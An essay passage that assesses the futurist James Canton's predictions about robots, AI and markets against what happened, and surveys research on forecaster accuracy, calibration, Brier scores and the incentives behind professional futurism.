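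Troy put Canton's dates to specialists, which few reporters on Canton have done. Tandy Trower, who ran the development of software agents at Microsoft, said that the software was nowhere near that level. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research agreed that brokers were under threat, but thought the threat came from online prices and research tools. They were right about the timing. The first well-known robo-advisers, online services that build and adjust a portfolio automatically, opened around 2010, and CFA Magazine's *My Favorite Robot* (2016) still described them as a growing trend. Even then they did less than Canton had predicted. They spread a client's money across cheap index funds and kept the tax bill down, but did not negotiate with anyone. Many financial planners adopted them as tools.

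In 2001 he told Assisted Living Today, a trade magazine for care-home operators, that "cyberdocs" and remote diagnosis would arrive over the next two to five years. He also predicted that life-size mobile robots able to do some household jobs would begin to appear within five or six years. In 2007 most household robots were vacuum cleaners. The company 1X opened orders for a humanoid home robot in October 2025, about 18 years after Canton's date.

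He was just as premature in 2009, when he advised on *Surrogates*, a film in which people stay at home and live through lifelike robots. "I think within 10 years you're going to have the world of the surrogates," he told Boyle in *The Science of 'Surrogates'*. By 2019 many people lived much of their lives through screens, but not through robot bodies. He also expected implants that help people with memory loss retrieve information to arrive well before drugs for memory loss. Doctors had been prescribing donepezil, which modestly eases the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease, since 1996, and no memory implant is on the market.

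Canton may be early because he bases his forecasts on prototypes. "I have seen the prototypes," he said of the digital agents in 1997, and in 2009 he told Boyle that he had seen work in the labs on full sensory feedback. According to one reader's online notes, *The Extreme Future* gives the rule that what is in the lab today is in the marketplace tomorrow. Such notes are weak evidence for the book's wording, but the rule fits the pattern. A prototype shows that something can work once in a demonstration, but most of the time it takes to reach the market is spent afterwards on cost, reliability and regulation.

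The publisher's blurb for *Future Smart* gives no date for the claim that smart machines would run 40% of businesses, but the press release of 28 January 2015 adds "by 2025". A publicist may have supplied the year. The claim cannot be proved wrong without a date, but with this one it is clearly wrong, since the Eurostat figure counts any use of AI, even a single tool in one department, and Canton's claim was about firms that machines design, manage and service.

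The companion claim, that 70% of the jobs available in 2025 did not exist in 2015, is wrong too. America's largest occupations in 2025 included care aides, shop assistants, fast-food workers and nurses. The economist David Autor and his colleagues estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940, so Canton was expecting a bigger change in ten years than the country had seen in almost eighty.

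Canton's 1999 forecast of superhuman computers missed its date but deserves some credit. In 2019, even the best language models could lose track of a story within a page. But leading systems now outperform most people at a wide range of intellectual work, which plenty of experts in 1999 would have thought absurd to expect this century. If computers become generally superior to people within a few years, his forecast of 15 to 20 years will have been off by about a decade, which is respectable for such a hard question.

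In A-Speakers' *Interview with Dr. James Canton* (2014), however, he left AI off his list of seven technologies that would transform the economy over the next decade. The list included nanotechnology, quantum technology and geoengineering. He might say that AI belonged under computing or robotics, but a client who read the list in September 2014 would have had no reason to single AI out. Four months later, the press release for *Future Smart* included a forecast that machines would run 40% of the world's businesses.

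### What he got right, and who else saw it coming

Canton has been most clearly right about the direction of change. The publisher wrote in its 2006 description of *The Extreme Future* that the rise of China would bring "a new global power struggle", and it has. Drones now dominate the fighting in Ukraine. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities, and software does much of the work of trading and managing portfolios.

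Most of this was already visible when he said it. Economists at Goldman Sachs had projected in 2003 that China's economy would overtake America's around 2040. The United States had been firing missiles from drones since 2001, and Boyle's article about *Surrogates* mentions such drones as part of current warfare. Driverless cars had finished a desert race in 2005, ten years before *Future Smart*. When Canton told Coast to Coast AM in 2015 that he envisioned computers trading stock, they already handled most of the volume on American exchanges. *How to Make Money in Microseconds*, in the London Review of Books, describes how warehouses of machines replaced the crowds on the trading floors. Even his 1997 suggestion that software would let small markets "like Jakarta" go digital came two years after Jakarta's exchange automated its trading.

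The broad claim that AI would matter by 2025 was also common. In Pew Research Center's *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014), a large majority of the experts surveyed expected major advances in AI and robotics over the coming decade. Constance DeVereaux, who reviewed *Future Smart* for Flagstaff Business News, thought Canton did "fairly well" at identifying past trends likely to continue, but that an attentive newspaper reader could find most of them unaided. She also quoted his admission that his forecasts "may be too tame, and some may be wrong", though his dated forecasts have rarely been too tame.

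Pointing out a trend that others have noticed still has some value, because many companies ignore even widely reported trends. A few of his descriptions also went beyond trends that others had noticed. In 1999 he told Smith that the seven billion chips unnoticed in car doors and refrigerators would one day connect wirelessly, and the number of connected devices has since passed that figure. The household agent he described in 2001 would remind people to take their medicine, switch the lights on and off and hold a conversation. In 2014 Amazon began selling a speaker that could do a basic version of this. The 2015 press release described digital teachers as the front end of "a massive cloud-based AI capacity", fluent in over 100 languages and able to teach any subject, which is close to how many students now use chatbots. It also predicted that such teachers would be in demand over human ones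 in more than 150 nations by 2030, which is still four years away.

Talking assistants were an old idea in Silicon Valley by then. In 1987 Apple, where Canton had worked in the early 1980s, released a concept video of a professor talking to one on his tablet. Canton took the idea seriously when many business readers did not, but he wrongly told them they would have such assistants almost at once.

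## What critics of professional futurism say, and how futurists reply

Like some other futurists, Canton is better at predicting the direction of change than its timing. Critics say that the best-known futurists are usually wrong, that many of their claims could not be disproved by any outcome, and that they predict what sells. Futurists mainly reply that they are trying to prepare people and should not be judged as if they were making predictions.

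### How often famous forecasters are right

Dan Luu, a programmer who has worked at Google, wanted to know which methods of long-range prediction work. To avoid hand-picking futurists, he started from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones and looked for predictions old enough to check. In about 2022, he graded the predictions as written, counting near misses as misses. He left out anything a futurist said only "may" happen, since such a claim is true whether or not the event happens.

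The highest score was only 10%, for Patrick Dixon, who writes about the future for business readers as Canton does. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularized the idea of accelerating technology, got 4 of 59 predictions right, or 7%. Luu took those predictions from a list that Kurzweil's associate Peter Diamandis had cited as proof of 86% accuracy. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on the part of his book *Visions* (1997) that Luu read.

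Canton is not on Luu's list, so he has no score. His teacher Toffler is, but Luu found most of the statements in *Future Shock* too vague to grade. Luu's explanation for the poor scores is more relevant to Canton than the scores themselves. The poor forecasters applied one or two big ideas to every subject, knew the subjects only superficially and seldom studied their own mistakes. Kurzweil's big idea was that technology speeds up its own growth. Kaku expected quantum physics, computing and biology to reinforce one another, which is very close to Canton's idea of convergence.

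A drawback of strict grading is that a prediction that comes true late scores the same as one that never does. Luu marked Kurzweil's prediction of translating telephones wrong because they barely worked in 2010, and he still thought them poor in 2022. Apple and Google now sell phones that translate calls as people speak. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, relied on more lenient assessments and placed Kurzweil's record between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu replied that Kurzweil's few correct predictions were mostly dull, such as the spread of cochlear implants, and did not depend on his theory of acceleration. That is a good answer about Kurzweil, but Luu's comparison with better forecasters is weaker because, as he admits, he chose them from memory. One of them, the programmer Steve Yegge, scored about 50% on just nine predictions.

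The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided hand-picked predictions by setting the questions himself and waiting to see what happened. He and the journalist Dan Gardner described the study in Cato Unbound's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011). Some 280 anonymous economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made about 28,000 predictions over many years. A typical question was whether inflation would rise, fall or stay the same. The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same, while formal statistical models beat everyone.

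Tetlock found that forecasters' qualifications and political views made little difference to their accuracy, but their style of thinking did. "Hedgehogs", a name he borrowed along with "foxes" from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, explained everything with one big idea, often called events certain or impossible, and did worse than chance. Foxes used many tools, doubted themselves and beat chance by a modest margin. Nobody has tested Canton in this way, but in his interviews he sounds like a hedgehog whose big idea is convergence.

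Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't* quotes Louis Menand's New Yorker review of Tetlock's book, which reported that the better known and more often quoted experts were, the less reliable their predictions were. Tetlock gave a plausible reason in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*. Television producers would rather invite an expert who is sure that Saudi Arabia will have a fundamentalist coup than one who thinks that probably not much will change. One spectacular correct call can also sustain a futurist's career for years, and Tetlock said on WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* that hedgehogs make more than their share of these calls, although their overall averages are worse.

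It is less clear how far any of this applies to technology. The economist Bryan Caplan objected in Econlib (2005) that Tetlock had left out questions the experts would have found too easy, so the study showed only that they were overconfident about disputed ones. Technology may also be more predictable than politics. Luu points out that someone in 1980 could reasonably guess that computers would keep getting smaller and faster, whereas the Arab Spring depended on a chain of accidents. Mullins checked 435 technology forecasts against events and found that every forecasting method did better than uninformed guesses, and that analysing trends did better than asking experts. Canton mostly follows trends, so it would be unfair to assume that he does no better than chance. Tetlock also told Knowledge at Wharton that people expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term,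 and Canton's dates do tend to be too early.

### Forecasts that cannot fail

A forecaster can avoid being wrong by predicting a bit of everything. When Smith asked in 1999 what kind of world the new technologies would create, Canton answered "the good, the bad and the ugly". The good was economic opportunity and wider education, the bad was identity theft and invasion of privacy, and the ugly was that systems would break down. He also said that people would rightly be uneasy about how much control they were giving to computers, an early version of his later warnings. On whether people could accept a bioengineered route to Nirvana, he said the answer might be yes or no, but it was "all going to happen in our lifetime".

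Expecting both good and bad results is sensible, but Canton did not say how likely he thought each was, so nobody can learn much from the outcome.

This kind of forecast can be graded if it comes with a probability. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they put at 70% happen about 70% of the time. When Tetlock's experts were 90% confident of something, it happened only about 70% of the time. Weather forecasters are much better calibrated, which Gardner and Tetlock attribute to making explicit predictions and getting quick, clear feedback.

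The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, grades forecasts one at a time. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower is better. For a forecast of 90%:

- If the event happens: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- If it does not happen: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

Someone who says 50% every time always scores 0.25. Experts who say 90% and are right 70% of the time average 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81, which is also 0.25, so their overconfidence cancels out the benefit of their knowledge. If they had said 70%, they would have scored better, averaging 0.21.

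The forecasts in the PR Newswire release for *Future Smart* have dates but no probabilities, only the word "will". Taken literally, "will" means 100%, and a miss at 100% scores 1, the worst possible result. Canton presumably meant something weaker, but his readers cannot tell whether he meant 60% or 95%, and a company would spend very different sums preparing for each.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, is an example of a more careful forecast about AI. The respondents were AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The questions were about artificial general intelligence, defined as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical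 tasks, and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80% by the 50% chance implied by their median date gives very roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

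Canton's 1999 forecast that computers would "surpass human intelligence", by contrast, had a date but no definition or probability. The panel may still be badly wrong. Its members also forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR had already measured one model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which suggests that the panel was too cautious. Because the question asked for a number, anyone can see the error, and the panel can correct for it.

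Tetlock advises forecasters to "keep brutally honest score", according to the Long Now Foundation's (2007) summary of one of his talks. The forecasting scholar Spyros Makridakis (2017) did this in *The forthcoming Artificial Intelligence (AI) revolution*, where he reviewed a paper he had written in 1995 about the world of 2015. He had correctly predicted that people would use a single computer to shop, bank, watch videos and get medical advice, and that wireless links would let them do so anywhere. He had missed the importance of the internet, smartphones, search engines and social networks. He sometimes marked himself generously, counting as correct a passage saying that by 2015 there would be "little need for people to do repetitive manual or mental tasks", although many people in warehouses and call centres still did such work that year. But he printed the old predictions beside his verdicts,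 so readers can judge them for themselves. No similar review by Canton was found.

Futurists can fairly reply that adding a number does not always improve a forecast, and that admitting ignorance is better than giving an unfounded probability. Luu criticises some recent AI forecasts for building elaborate models around one guessed figure. Luu also thought that John Naisbitt, who wrote *Megatrends*, had described the general direction of change better than almost anyone else on the list, though his claims were too vague to score. A manager could have learned something from *Megatrends* but could not have known in advance which parts to trust.

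### Who gains from a forecast

The philosopher Carissa Véliz (2026), in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, is suspicious of forecasts for a different reason. She argues that an executive may frighten the public into giving him more power by promising to control the technology he is building. She was responding in September 2026 to a burst of alarming statements about AI from prominent people in technology, including claims of a more than 10% chance that AI would destroy humanity by 2030. She advises readers to ask who is making a prediction, what evidence they have and who benefits if others believe it.

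Her questions also apply to cheerful predictions. She is equally scornful of the executive who says his product will be the most important in history, because people who believe him will buy it and help make the prediction true. Canton also has something to sell. The *Future Smart* release promises that readers who understand the coming trends will avoid risk and find "profitable opportunities". Predicting early dates suits his business, because clients who think change is close have more reason to pay for advice now.

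Gloomy forecasts sell too. Canton was also selling the book that led Blanchard to accuse him of fear-mongering about energy. Luu looked informally at well-known pessimists and found them no more accurate than the optimists. The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by saying that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. When they did not, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s".

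A forecaster with a motive for making a prediction can still be right, though, just as people who sell smoke alarms are right that houses burn down. Véliz's questions are a good reason to ask for evidence, but readers have to judge that evidence separately from the motives of whoever provides it, whether that is Canton or the writers who fear catastrophe.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that clients drop forecasters who are often wrong. In Cato Unbound's *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (2011), he described trying to sell companies internal betting markets on questions such as when a project would finish. The companies usually accepted that these markets were cheap and more accurate but still did not want them. Hanson had also heard of a media firm that dropped a large project to record pundits' predictions, supposedly because readers were not interested. If buyers care little about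 accuracy, a long career as a futurist is weak evidence of accurate forecasts.

### Preparing people instead of predicting

Perhaps buyers are paying for something other than predictions. In August 2016 General David Perkins, then head of the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command, opened a conference of the Mad Scientist initiative, to which Canton later contributed his podcasts, by complaining of "a preoccupation with trying to predict the future". According to *'Mad scientists' consider the security environment of 2050* (Sheftick, 2016), Perkins asked his advisers to describe the future, not predict it. He wanted them to understand which conditions might change, without "hardwiring" a solution. An army that settles on one forecast gives its enemies time to adapt. He said American forces had the best targeting in the world, so their opponents stopped wearing uniforms, blended in with civilians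 and went underground.

The World Economic Forum (2024) makes a similar case for scenarios in business, arguing that prediction works for clear questions in stable conditions but can do harm when nobody knows which variables matter. Some forecasters hope to be wrong. In an extract from her book *Imaginable* in Publishers Weekly (2022), the futurist Jane McGonigal asks whether people facing a likely catastrophe would rather be correct or change what happens. A warning that leads people to prevent a catastrophe will look like a failed prediction, and strict grading would penalize the forecaster who gave it.

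Even Tetlock supports part of this defence. He told Knowledge at Wharton that political experts are "not very good at forecasting" but are very good at asking insightful questions and imagining possible futures. He and Gardner also recommend preparing for surprises. The Christchurch earthquake of 2011 killed 185 people, while a somewhat larger one in Haiti the year before killed hundreds of thousands. New Zealand's builders had followed strict standards, although nobody there had predicted the date.

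Publishers Weekly's reviewer wrote in 2006 that Canton's goal "isn't predicting" and that his scenarios were meant to start debates. This defence suits the scenarios well, because the second-person stories and the three futures of 2009 can be useful even if nothing in them happens.

But Canton also predicts, and says so. "I'm forecasting," he told Smith about computers that would surpass human intelligence, and a little later, "I'm predicting, as a futurist." His publicity makes stronger claims. Penguin Random House (2007) sold *The Extreme Future* as "the essential forecasting handbook" by a man known for "accurate and bold forecasts". TEDxMarin said he had been "insightfully predicting" key trends for over 30 years, and APB still offers clients "specific forecasts and models". Canton may not have written these lines, but claimed success at prediction is a large part of how he is marketed.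 His phrase "predictive awareness" covers both aims. In *Prepare for the Future Using Predictive Awareness*, a video for the International Federation of Accountants, he recommends it as a way to spot new services and get ready for change.

Preparing for the future still requires predicting it. Gardner and Tetlock point out that Tokyo builds its skyscrapers to the highest earthquake standards because a major earthquake there is almost certain. Elsewhere the same standards might waste money, and builders can only decide by estimating how likely an earthquake is. Businesses face the same problem with technology, where the timing often matters most. A broker who rebuilt the firm around trading bots on Canton's 1997 timetable would have been about a decade early, and might well have gone bankrupt before the bots were ready.

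The best evidence for the futurists' defence would be a comparison between organisations that took a futurist's advice and similar ones that did not. Canton's institute has advised clients since 1990, long enough to attempt such a comparison, but none seems to exist.
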